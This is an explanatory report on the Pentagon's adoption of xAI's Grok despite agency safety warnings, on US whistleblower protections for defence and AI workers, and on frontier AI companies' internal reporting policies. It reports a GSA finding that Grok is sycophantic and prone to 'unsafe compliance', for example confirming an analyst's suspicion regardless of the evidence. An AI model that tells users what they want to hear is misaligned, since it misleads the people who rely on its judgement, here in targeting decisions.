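The case has some relevance because the armed forces rely on a version of the same model. If a senior manager did misdescribe a model to European regulators, a military customer should test Grok for itself instead of relying on xAI's description. Ba left in the month that xAI's agreement on classified use became public, so he can't be the reason for distrust today. Musk, who wanted the testing done according to Kim, is still at the company.

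### From a $200 million ceiling to classified networks

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The award to xAI came within days of the "MechaHitler" episode. A former Pentagon contracting official said it "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, questioned whether Musk's earlier work for the government had helped his company. The late addition justifies the question but doesn't show that Musk influenced the award.

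In January 2026 Hegseth announced at SpaceX that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks. Days earlier, Grok had caused an international outcry by generating sexualised images of people without their consent. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked it and that a British regulator was investigating.

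xAI then signed an agreement covering classified systems, a defence official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) on 23 February. It accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing. A signed agreement isn't the same as technical clearance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the next day that xAI considered Grok ready for classified settings, but attributed this to a senior Pentagon official relaying the company's view.

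The first firm evidence that Grok was in classified use came from an unrelated lawsuit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI for running gas turbines without permits to power a data centre in Mississippi. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on national security grounds. According to The Decoder, it submitted a statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, that Grok was one of four models supporting "mission-critical operations across Secret and Top-Secret classified networks". Grok must therefore have been cleared by mid-June, but the exact date isn't public.

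Stanley also said under oath that Grok was in use within Project Maven, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. Arab News quotes him as saying that the Maven Smart System had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, while a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the Justice Department attributed those strikes to Grok itself. Arab News' account is more plausible because Maven combines many tools. The filing didn't describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. The government also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, since it was arguing that xAI's power supply should stay on.

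On 31 August Grok joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's everyday AI platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok was cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon had put Grok on Top Secret networks at least two months earlier.

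### What officials warned about

Officials did warn about Grok before the February agreement. Most of the evidence comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed people. The Journal's report and later retellings of it describe warnings from four places:

- **The National Security Agency** finished a classified review of several models in November 2024. It found security concerns particular to Grok, which put off some parts of the Pentagon.
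- **The Pentagon's AI office** declined to pursue Grok under President Biden. Staff thought that xAI's training data was hard to trace, that the chatbot's safeguards were weak and that the company had done too little to attack its own model in search of flaws.
- **The Pentagon's responsible-AI team**, led by Matthew Johnson, sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety and its fit with government ethics standards.
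- **The General Services Administration (GSA)**, which buys for the civilian government, concluded that Grok-4 fell short of the safety standards needed for everyday government work, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*.

The GSA's experts called Grok sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear. If an analyst suspected that a convoy was carrying missiles, such a model could confirm the suspicion whatever the images showed. The experts also thought biased data could easily corrupt Grok. They wrote that its failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", which suggests that the problem was worst when nobody had added extra safeguards.

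Some of these warnings carry more weight than others. The NSA's review was 15 months old when xAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon, and it predated Grok-4. The GSA tested a newer model, but for civilian offices. Grok may suit some military tasks particularly well, since officials found it good at playing an adversary in war games. That would justify approving it for war games, but xAI's agreement allows all lawful uses.

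Officials with no stake in Kim's dismissal made a similar complaint about too little testing. Their complaint makes his description of xAI's priorities more believable, though it can't show why Ba dismissed him.

Johnson stepped down in mid-February, about ten days before the agreement became public. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that he left partly because safety had become an afterthought in the Pentagon's push to expand AI. Asked for comment, he pointed to a post praising his team, who he said had faced "impossible situations". *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, claims that his memos received "little to no attention", but the Journal's account doesn't establish what his superiors did with them.

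### Who went ahead, and on what grounds

The GSA's warning went furthest, reaching the White House. The agency's head, Ed Forst, alerted officials there in late December and early January, according to The Insider's *WSJ*, a Russian-language summary of the Journal's report. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then contacted a senior xAI executive, who told her the company was working on the problems.

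Wiles was satisfied. The Insider attributes this to the executive's answer, while Dnes.bg's *Grok на Мъск ще бъде използван от Пентагона въпреки опасенията за безопасността* says that Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA official, persuaded her by explaining that Grok's government platform was separate from the public one. Both explanations may be true. A separate platform reasonably addresses fears about leaked chats or the public image tools, and it could have stricter safeguards, but separation alone doesn't make the underlying model less sycophantic. The Pentagon's later Impact Level 5 clearance doesn't address sycophancy either, because it concerns whether a system can hold sensitive data securely.

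Gruenbaum told the Journal that the GSA had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on schedule. Yet in late February the GSA's platform for trying out AI models displayed xAI's logo without offering Grok, largely because of safety concerns. The warning therefore had some effect on civilian use, while the Pentagon went ahead with Grok on classified networks.

No public document identifies a Pentagon official who weighed and rejected Johnson's memos. Hegseth championed Grok and is responsible for the department's decision, but it isn't known whether he read the memos. His public reasons were speed and freedom from what he called "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". A Pentagon official later told Vincent that having several suppliers prevents dependence on any one of them. That is a sound reason to want a second model on classified networks, where Claude had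 been the only one, but it doesn't address a finding that Grok is easy to manipulate. Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, told the Journal only that the department was "excited" to have xAI on board.

Senator Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 15 March, asking for the agreement, the agencies' findings and an account of how the Pentagon had dealt with each concern. She also asked whether the department had put Grok through the testing and evaluation it normally requires for purchases, and what would stop the chatbot from contributing to targeting errors. She set a deadline of 30 March, and no public answer has been reported. Her letter mostly repeats press reports, so it adds little evidence that the warnings were right.

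## What the law gives a defence AI employee who reports a danger

Devin Kim is suing xAI under California law, and Jacob Miller took his complaint against Shield AI to in-house judges at the federal Labor Department. Each needed a statute that covered his case, because in every American state except Montana a private employer may generally dismiss someone for any reason or none unless a law forbids that reason. No general federal law forbids dismissal over a safety warning, but Congress has passed separate laws for defence contracts, fraud, aviation and workplaces, and the states have added their own.

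A report is a protected disclosure if its content and recipient meet a statute's conditions, and punishing someone for making one is unlawful. An engineer who sends the same warning to the head of quality and to a journalist may be protected for only one of them.

### The defence-contractor statute

Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Contractor employees*, is the closest fit for most of the people in these cases. It protects employees of companies with Defense Department contracts or subcontracts who report gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, a violation of law related to a contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A reasonable belief is enough, so an engineer who turns out to be wrong about a hazard can still be protected.

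The statute covers reports of mismanagement, waste and lawbreaking only if they relate to a government contract, but it sets no such limit on reports of danger. An employee of a company with one Navy contract can therefore argue that the law covers a warning about a drone the company built with its own money. Employees of a start-up with no contract or subcontract are not covered. Those at a start-up whose only military money comes through an "other transaction" agreement, the type that funds Shield AI's X-BAT, may not be covered either. This is because the statute defines a contractor as someone with a "contract", and lawyers usually don't consider these agreements contracts.

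The report must also go to someone on a list:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a government department
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress
- a Defense Department employee who oversees or manages the contract
- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
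- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the company whose job is to investigate, discover or address misconduct

Congress extended the law in 2013 to cover warnings made inside the company, so an employee who gives one can now be protected, but may not be if it goes to the wrong colleague. A head of quality probably qualifies as a recipient, but a fellow test engineer doesn't. Whether Miller's mishap review board qualifies could be disputed, since investigating a crash isn't quite the same as investigating misconduct.

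President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks for information about their work, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. A directive can't repeal a statute, so an employee who goes to a member of Congress should still be protected, but their employer may be less willing to confirm what they say.

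An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, who has 180 days to investigate, or up to 360 if the employee agrees. The head of the agency then has 30 days to order a remedy or refuse one. Remedies include reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal costs. This leaves the decision to a department that may badly want the company's product. But if the agency head refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, the employee has two years to bring a new case in federal court, with a jury if either side wants one. The inspector general's findings are admissible there, so a weak investigation can hurt the employee's case.

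The rules on proof favour employees. An employee only has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, and evidence that the manager knew of the report and acted soon afterwards is often enough. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee even without the report.

The inspector general's semiannual reports to Congress list the number of reprisal complaints, including those from contractors' employees, and the number upheld. They don't break the figures down by industry, so readers can't use them to work out a success rate for drone or AI companies. Any overall rate that a company or campaigner quotes also depends on the denominator, because the office closes many complaints without a full investigation. In a hypothetical case where 100 people complained, and investigators fully examined 20 complaints and upheld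 four, the rate would be 4 percent of all complaints or 20 percent of those fully investigated.

Employees sometimes win in court. A federal jury in Colorado found a defence contractor liable under this statute and for wrongful discharge, and a judgment of 28 October 2026 awarded the former employee $1.2 million (Dupont, 2026, *DOD Contractor Owes $1.2M In Whistleblower Suit, Jury Says*).

Congress came close to widening the statute in 2026. The Senate passed a bill without objection on 21 May (U.S. Senate, 2026), and the House passed another of the same name on 20 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, 2026). The House bill would extend protection to former employees and contractors, according to Whistleblower LLC's *Senate Mulls Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors* (2026). As introduced, it also protected people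 who refuse unlawful orders and barred companies from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to make employees give up their rights, according to congress.wiki's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025). As of 11 November, section 4701 contained none of these changes.

The bills also deal with reprisals that a federal employee orders. Under the present text, a company can't excuse a reprisal by saying that an official requested it, unless the official had authority to give the order and left the company no choice.

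### The False Claims Act

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government falsely, or uses a false record to get a bill paid, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but excludes honest mistakes.

A private person may bring the case on the government's behalf. They file it under seal, so it stays secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. If the case succeeds, they generally receive 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered when the department takes over and 25 to 30 percent when it doesn't.

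If Shield AI altered mishap data to win Navy contracts, as Miller alleges, the False Claims Act could cost it more than any other law. The false data must have been material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government knew the truth and kept paying, this was strong evidence that the falsehood was not material. A company could cite the Pentagon's talk of embracing risk and breaking things to argue that false crash data was not material either. But a buyer can accept crashes and still want accurate figures about them. The Act could apply to false statements made to the Greek military only if the US government had funded or handled the purchase.

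The act's retaliation clause protects employees, contractors and agents who help such a case or make other efforts to stop the fraud. They have three years to sue directly in federal court and may recover double back pay. Many courts require them to prove that the company would not have punished them without the report, which is harder than proving that the report contributed to the punishment. The report also has to concern fraud, so the clause does not protect an engineer who writes only that a propeller is dangerous. It probably does protect an engineer who writes that the company is hiding propeller injuries to get paid.

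### AIR21 and Miller's filing

AIR21 is the whistleblower provision of a 2000 aviation law. According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid* (2026), it covers airlines and companies that hold Federal Aviation Administration certificates for the design, production or airworthiness of aircraft. It also covers their suppliers, as well as contractors and subcontractors that do safety-sensitive work for them.

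A military drone generally needs no civil design certificate, so a drone maker can fall outside AIR21. But some companies fly prototypes in civil airspace under experimental airworthiness certificates, and the desk aid lists airworthiness certificates and does not exclude experimental ones. No public database lists the holders, so an employee may have to ask the FAA whether their employer has one.

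Employees can report any suspected breach of FAA rules or other federal aviation-safety law to their employer or to the government. They don't have to cite the rule, but they must give enough detail for someone to investigate. OSHA's examples of protected concerns include falsified records. The test of proof is the same as in section 4701. OSHA defines a contributing factor as one that "in any way affects the outcome of a decision".

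An employee has only 90 days to file an AIR21 complaint with OSHA, which handles these cases for the Labor Department. OSHA can order reinstatement, back pay and damages. Either side then has 30 days to ask for a new hearing before an administrative law judge. A company's objection automatically suspends every part of the order except reinstatement. Unlike section 4701, AIR21 doesn't let an employee move a slow case to a federal trial court.

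Neither Reuters (2026) nor Claims Journal names the statute behind Miller's filing with the Labor Department's judges. AIR21 is the most likely one, because these judges hear AIR21 cases and Miller's complaint is about air safety. Section 4701 complaints go to the inspector general, fraud claims go to court, and federal workplace-safety complaints don't reach these judges. But this is an inference, because cases under other whistleblower laws also go to them.

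If Reuters is right that the May 2026 filing went to the judges' office, the case probably began earlier. An AIR21 complaint starts with OSHA and reaches a judge only after OSHA has issued findings and someone has objected to them. If Miller objected, OSHA had presumably rejected at least part of his complaint. Reuters reports no such finding, and may have used the judges' office as a loose name for the whole process. A complaint about his leave in December 2025 had to reach OSHA no later than the end of March 2026.

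Shield AI could argue that AIR21 doesn't cover it, or challenge the Labor Department's in-house judges. The Trump administration stopped defending the rules that protect these judges from removal (Bloomberg Law, *DOJ Ends Defense of In-House Judge in Comcast Whistleblower Case*, 2025). But a federal court in Virginia later refused to let Comcast move its dispute with whistleblowers to federal court (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Denies Comcast Bid to Move Whistleblower Case From DOL*, 2025). A trucking company has since brought a similar challenge in Texas (Bloomberg Law, *Trucking Company Challenges Labor Department In-House Judges*, 2025).

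Miller's separate lawsuit in a Texas federal court must rest on something other than AIR21. A section 4701 claim over his leave would have been too early, because fewer than 210 days had passed since December when he sued on 28 May. He could have brought a section 4701 claim only if the Pentagon had already refused him a remedy, or if he had complained to the inspector general by 30 October 2025 about an earlier reprisal, such as his removal from the board. Texas law gives private employees little help, mainly protecting those fired solely for refusing to commit a crime.

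### Workplace-safety law

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects nearly every private employee, but only for complaints about hazards at work. It is therefore more useful for reporting dangers at Anduril's rocket plant than dangers in its software. A technician at the plant could complain about the missing alarm or an engineer's unsuitable gloves, and a Shield AI employee could complain that the propeller endangers the company's own deck crew.

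OSHA gives an example of how the subjects can overlap. Air ambulance crews complained about mould in their bunkhouse and about being too ill and tired to fly safely. Section 11(c) could protect the complaint about mould, and AIR21 could protect the one about flying.

Employees have 30 days to complain under section 11(c) of the federal workplace-safety law. They can't sue under it themselves, so they have a case in court only if the U.S. Department of Labor decides to sue for them. The department sued VRP Group, a company in Gainesville, which it found had dismissed an employee over a good-faith health and safety complaint.

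### California's general law and the Wisk lawsuit

California's section 1102.5 is broader than any of these federal laws. It protects an employee who reports information that they reasonably believe shows a breach of any federal or state law, or of a local, state or federal rule. The report can go to the government, to a person with authority over the employee, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Kim relies on this section in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, published.

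California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a whistleblower's report counts even if the recipient already knows about the problem. In that case, described by Perkins Coie, an employer threatened a worker over her immigration status and dismissed her, and a trial court had rejected her whistleblower claim. The ruling helps employees in companies like these, where the manager who receives a warning may also be the one who decided to go ahead with a flight.

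California also uses the contributing-factor test, which the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). A company that loses owes damages and a $10,000 civil penalty, and courts can make it pay the employee's legal fees. Since 2024 the law has presumed retaliation when the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, though the employer can rebut the presumption. Shield AI and Anduril are both headquartered in California, but an Anduril worker in Mississippi will struggle to rely on California law.

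Briahna O'Neill's suit against Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is a good comparison from civil aviation. O'Neill managed software integration for the four-seat pilotless air taxi that Wisk is developing. She alleges that by January 2025 the aircraft's flight and navigation software had about 1,200 known defects, and that the team responsible had done no unit testing, which checks each piece of code separately. Her own team's software had 12 to 15 defects, according to AIN's *Wisk and Boeing Sued over eVTOL Software Safety Claims* (2026). The flight-control software may have more defects because it is larger, so the missing tests are stronger evidence of a problem than the difference in defects.

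O'Neill says managers cut testing to keep a first-flight date of May 2025. She filed internal reports in February and March of that year, according to The Seattle Times' *Wisk, Boeing’s air taxi firm, rushed software testing, ex-employee claims*. In her formal report of 19 March, she said the cuts violated DO-178C, the FAA-recognised standard for aviation software. Wisk fired her 12 days later. The aircraft first flew in December, seven months late.

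Wisk and Boeing declined to comment on the case. According to the lawsuit, her manager told her that she had created an "environment that hinders collaboration" and "program delays". If the delays were the extra weeks she wanted for testing, a jury may conclude that Wisk dismissed her for her warning. But Wisk could show that she was hard to work with, even if she was right about the software.

Her evidence is stronger in some ways than what is publicly known of Miller's. She can cite a written standard, a formal report and a precise interval of 12 days. Colleagues also wrote to managers in her defence, and a senior engineer told the chief executive that "our software is in a terrible state". All of this comes from her complaint or from messages she and others supplied, and no court has ruled on it.

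O'Neill sued under section 1102.5 and section 6310, California's law on reporting unsafe working conditions. Section 6310 may fit less well, because her reports were about future passengers. An appeals court had already applied it narrowly in Veto v. Boeing, reproduced in FlawFinder's *FlawCheck Citator*. The judges cited an earlier case in which an employee's complaint that her supervisor drove a golf cart without a licence did not convey a workplace hazard. O'Neill might convince a court that test crews were at risk too.

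AIR21's 90-day deadline for complaining to OSHA passed on 29 June 2025. O'Neill filed her lawsuit exactly a year later, which California's longer deadline allowed. Neither report mentions an earlier complaint to OSHA. She also accuses Wisk of sex discrimination, and she is asking for compensation but not for her old job back.

### The main routes compared

The table covers claims of retaliation. It leaves out the False Claims Act's separate suit to recover the government's money.

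| Law | Whose employees | Subject of the report | Recipient | Deadline | Proof of cause | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4701 | Defense Department contractors and subcontractors | Contract-related wrongdoing, or a substantial public danger | The seven kinds of recipient listed above | 3 years, to the inspector general | Contributing factor | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs |
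| False Claims Act | Any company, including its contractors and agents | Fraud against the US government | Courts, the government or the employer | 3 years, in court | Usually that the punishment would not have happened otherwise | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
| AIR21 | Airlines, holders of FAA certificates, and their suppliers | Breaches of aviation-safety law | Employer or federal government | 90 days, to OSHA | Contributing factor | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs |
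| Section 11(c) | Nearly all private employers | Workplace hazards | Employer or government | 30 days, to OSHA | That the punishment would not have happened otherwise | Reinstatement and back pay, if the Labor Department sues |
| California's section 1102.5 | Employers in California | Breach of any law or regulation | Government, a superior, or a colleague able to investigate or correct it | 3 years in court, or 1 year to the Labor Commissioner | Contributing factor | Reinstatement, damages, $10,000 penalty, legal costs |

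### Classified information

None of these laws lets an employee give classified information to anyone who lacks the right clearance or a need to know it. The Pentagon's procurement rules confirm that the contractor statute creates no new right to disclose such information. An engineer who gives a classified crash report to a newspaper can face prosecution under the Espionage Act, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence.

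An employee can still report a danger to cleared people, including a manager or security officer on the same program, the government official in charge of the contract, the inspector general, and the congressional committees that oversee the program. The inspector general has secure channels for complaints that contain secrets.

A complaint often doesn't need to contain classified information. The sentence "The crash report leaves out a fault recorded in the flight log" may be unclassified even if the log is secret, and the investigator can then obtain the log. The employee should ask a security officer or the inspector general's staff before sending the complaint, because even the aircraft's existence may be classified. Export controls can also restrict sharing unclassified technical data about a military drone with foreigners.

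Section 4701 has a large exception for intelligence work. It doesn't protect a contractor's employee who reports on an intelligence agency's activity, or on something they discovered while working for one. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic who finds a danger on a project for the National Security Agency wouldn't be protected by it, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon. A separate law protects intelligence contractors' employees who report to inspectors general or the congressional intelligence committees, but it leaves enforcement to the president and gives the employees no right to sue.

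An employee with a security clearance can also lose it, and lose their job as a result. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally refused to review whether the government was right to revoke a clearance.

### What a nondisclosure agreement can forbid

A company can use a nondisclosure agreement to stop employees from publishing designs, customers' names or test data, or giving them to a rival. It can usually enforce the agreement against someone who gives trade secrets to a journalist, even if the story is true.

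A company can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop an employee from reporting wrongdoing to the government. No agreement can waive the whistleblower rights in section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code, and contractors must tell their employees about those rights in writing. Federal procurement rules also forbid contractors to make employees sign agreements that restrict them from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. The Act doesn't give employees permission to copy a whole server, and courts often look at whether a whistleblower took more than the report required.

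Even if Amy Liu had signed the agreement she alleges Clarifai offered her, the company could not lawfully have used it to stop her from telling the Pentagon's inspector general about the hacked server. But a broad promise of silence, or a ban on criticism like those in OpenAI's former exit agreements, may deter employees who don't know this from making a report that the law allows.

Talking to the press is riskier, because none of the statutes in the table lists journalists among the recipients of protected reports. However, a federal court in Kansas held in 1982 that workplace-safety law protected an employee who had spoken to a newspaper. Federal labour law may also protect non-managers who go to the press together about their working conditions. The Anduril workers who spoke anonymously to WIRED about their plant had some legal arguments for protection, though the former managers among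 them had fewer.

British law applies to Google DeepMind's researchers in London. It voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so the company's lifelong ban on disparagement can't lawfully stop one. But it protects disclosures to the press only under strict conditions, and disagreement with a military contract would not be enough by itself.

### AI laws and the drone makers

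California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally.

The act protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the act or a specific danger from a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon and kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a researcher at OpenAI who objects to the Pentagon's lawful use of a model for targeting can't rely on the act's protection. Kim couldn't either, because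 he lost his job before the law took effect.

Shield AI expects revenue of more than $540 million in 2026, according to Claims Journal. That is above SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers, but a company must also have trained a model of the required size to qualify, and there is no public sign that Shield AI or Anduril has. A drone maker does not become the developer of such a model simply by licensing it from someone else and using it.

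The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover drone makers and has no threshold for revenue or computing power. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still a bill in December 2026. It would protect people who report breaches of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. An employee could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court. The bill would probably cover a warning that Shield AI's software had failed to detect a Cessna, but not one about an exposed propeller, which has little to do with AI.

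In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, and an employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. But the AI Act excludes systems made or used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so an employee who reported a fault in an autopilot sold only to navies would not be reporting a breach of the act. If the company also sold the autopilot for inspecting pipelines, the exclusion would not cover that version. The directive also applies to other areas of EU law, including transport safety, and member states may go further in their own laws.

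### An altered crash report

Suppose a flight-test engineer works in San Diego for a company that has a Navy contract and an FAA certificate for its test drones. On 11 January 2027 she compares a crash report sent to the Navy with the drone's flight log. The log shows a control fault shortly before impact, but the report lists wind as the cause. She suspects somebody removed the mention of the fault from an earlier draft.

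On 13 January she writes to the head of quality, who investigates misconduct. She attaches the two passages, explains why the difference could endanger crews, and asks whether the Navy is paying for the drone based on the report. She doesn't claim to know who changed the report or why, since investigators may have found evidence that the log was wrong. On 3 February the company fires her.

She has until 5 March to complain to OSHA under workplace safety law, but this claim is weak unless the fault also endangered the company's own crew.

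The deadline under **AIR21** is 4 May. It is hard for her to show that a report to the Navy involved civil aviation-safety law, but she has a better case if the company gave the FAA the same report.

Under section 4701, the employee complains to the inspector general on 1 March 2027, though her deadline is 3 February 2030. The inspector general has until 28 August 2027 to report. If the Pentagon has issued no order by 27 September 2027, she can sue until 27 September 2029. If she agrees to the longest extension of the inspector general's deadline, she may have to wait until 25 March 2028 to sue. She is wise to file early, because the inspector general may decline a complaint that another proceeding she started has already dealt with.

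Under the False Claims Act, the employee has until February 2030 to file a retaliation claim. If she also wants to sue on the government's behalf to recover its money, she should file sooner, because someone else may file the same allegations first. If she files that suit on 3 May 2027, it will stay secret until at least 2 July, and often much longer.

Under California law, she has until 3 February 2028 to complain to the Labor Commissioner and until 3 February 2030 to sue. The company dismissed her three weeks after her report, so the law presumes retaliation unless the company rebuts it. If she had worked at a test range in Texas, she would probably not have this claim.

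SB 53 and the EU rules don't help her. Most of these claims are about her job, so they don't correct the crash report. Somebody has to tell the Navy to get it corrected. If she also writes to the official managing the contract on 13 January, section 4701 covers that message too, and the Navy can ask for the flight log before anyone flies the drone again.

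## How frontier AI developers handle internal warnings

The whistleblower statutes mostly protect an employee's job and largely leave the company to decide how to handle the warning itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both published rules for handling internal warnings after a public row in 2024 over OpenAI's treatment of departing staff.

### The exit agreements and the right-to-warn letter

In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman acknowledged that the clause about shares existed, but said OpenAI had never used it. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for insiders at AI companies, OpenAI then dropped the ban on criticism from future contracts and released former employees from it unless the company had made the same promise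 to them. Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard agreements and said it wouldn't enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

Safety staff were leaving OpenAI at the same time. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned that month, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern across technology companies in which executives support a safety team for a while, lose enthusiasm as commercial pressure grows, and finally dissolve it in a reorganisation, announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Such a company has fewer people whose job is to give warnings, so it rarely has to reject one.

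In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. They wanted anonymous ways to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and others, a culture that accepts open criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections*.

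A month later, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and made workers give up any right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. It isn't publicly known whether the commission took any action. OpenAI (2026) says its policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

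### What the three companies have published

OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and issued a revised version on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI a detailed critique of the earlier version, so AIWI was partly judging changes it had asked for.

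OpenAI's policy treats reports of misconduct differently from other reports. It defines misconduct as breaking the law or company rules, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days.

OpenAI defines an "AI safety concern" as any good-faith worry that a model or product could harm someone. It prefers that employees first raise concerns in ordinary meetings. If that fails or feels unsafe, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that Compliance runs. Compliance then asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can close the matter or refer it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (which advises those leaders on dangerous models), or the board's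 Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

A breach of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, could be classed as either misconduct or a safety concern. Intentional violations of safety policies count as misconduct, but OpenAI also lists noncompliance with the framework as an example of a safety concern. An employee who notices that a team skipped a test usually can't tell whether it did so on purpose, so a lot depends on how Compliance classifies the report.

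The lighter process is defensible because two competent researchers can disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and an investigator can't settle that by interviewing them. But the review mainly checks how a decision was reached, so a badly wrong decision could pass. The review would still have been an improvement for Alex Turner at Google, who never learned whether anyone with authority had considered his proposal.

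OpenAI's staff may report concerns to any outside authority, including Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first. This does not extend to the press, and OpenAI counts unauthorised "media leaks" as misconduct.

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The following month, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic would soon become the second major AI company to publish one. On 24 March, Anthropic (2026) posted an updated version of the policy, which also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach.

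Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three internal channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The published reporting rules cover only the framework. AIWI points out that these rules are not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that weren't public at the time of its review.

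In that narrow area, Anthropic promises more than OpenAI does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets staff choose between recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the framework. If the report is about that officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, recording its findings and updating the board every quarter on all reports, including those it couldn't substantiate. Devin Kim alleges that his own supervisor at xAI kept him from presenting his findings, and a second recipient is an easy safeguard against that.

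The framework concerns catastrophic risks, so an Anthropic employee who thought Claude was misidentifying vehicles for a military customer would probably have to raise the concern through the general forum or under the unpublished policies.

Google's practice is harder to describe. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* listed Google DeepMind among the developers without a public policy, and Transformer's December 2025 count of developers with one still did not include Google. The table's "not published" entry for Google is as of the end of 2025.

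| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policy | Published; covers misconduct and AI safety | Published for breaches of its safety framework; wider policies not public when AIWI reviewed them | Not published |
| Anonymous channel | Integrity Line, run by Compliance | Yes, for breaches of the framework | Says it has "dedicated channels"; details not published |
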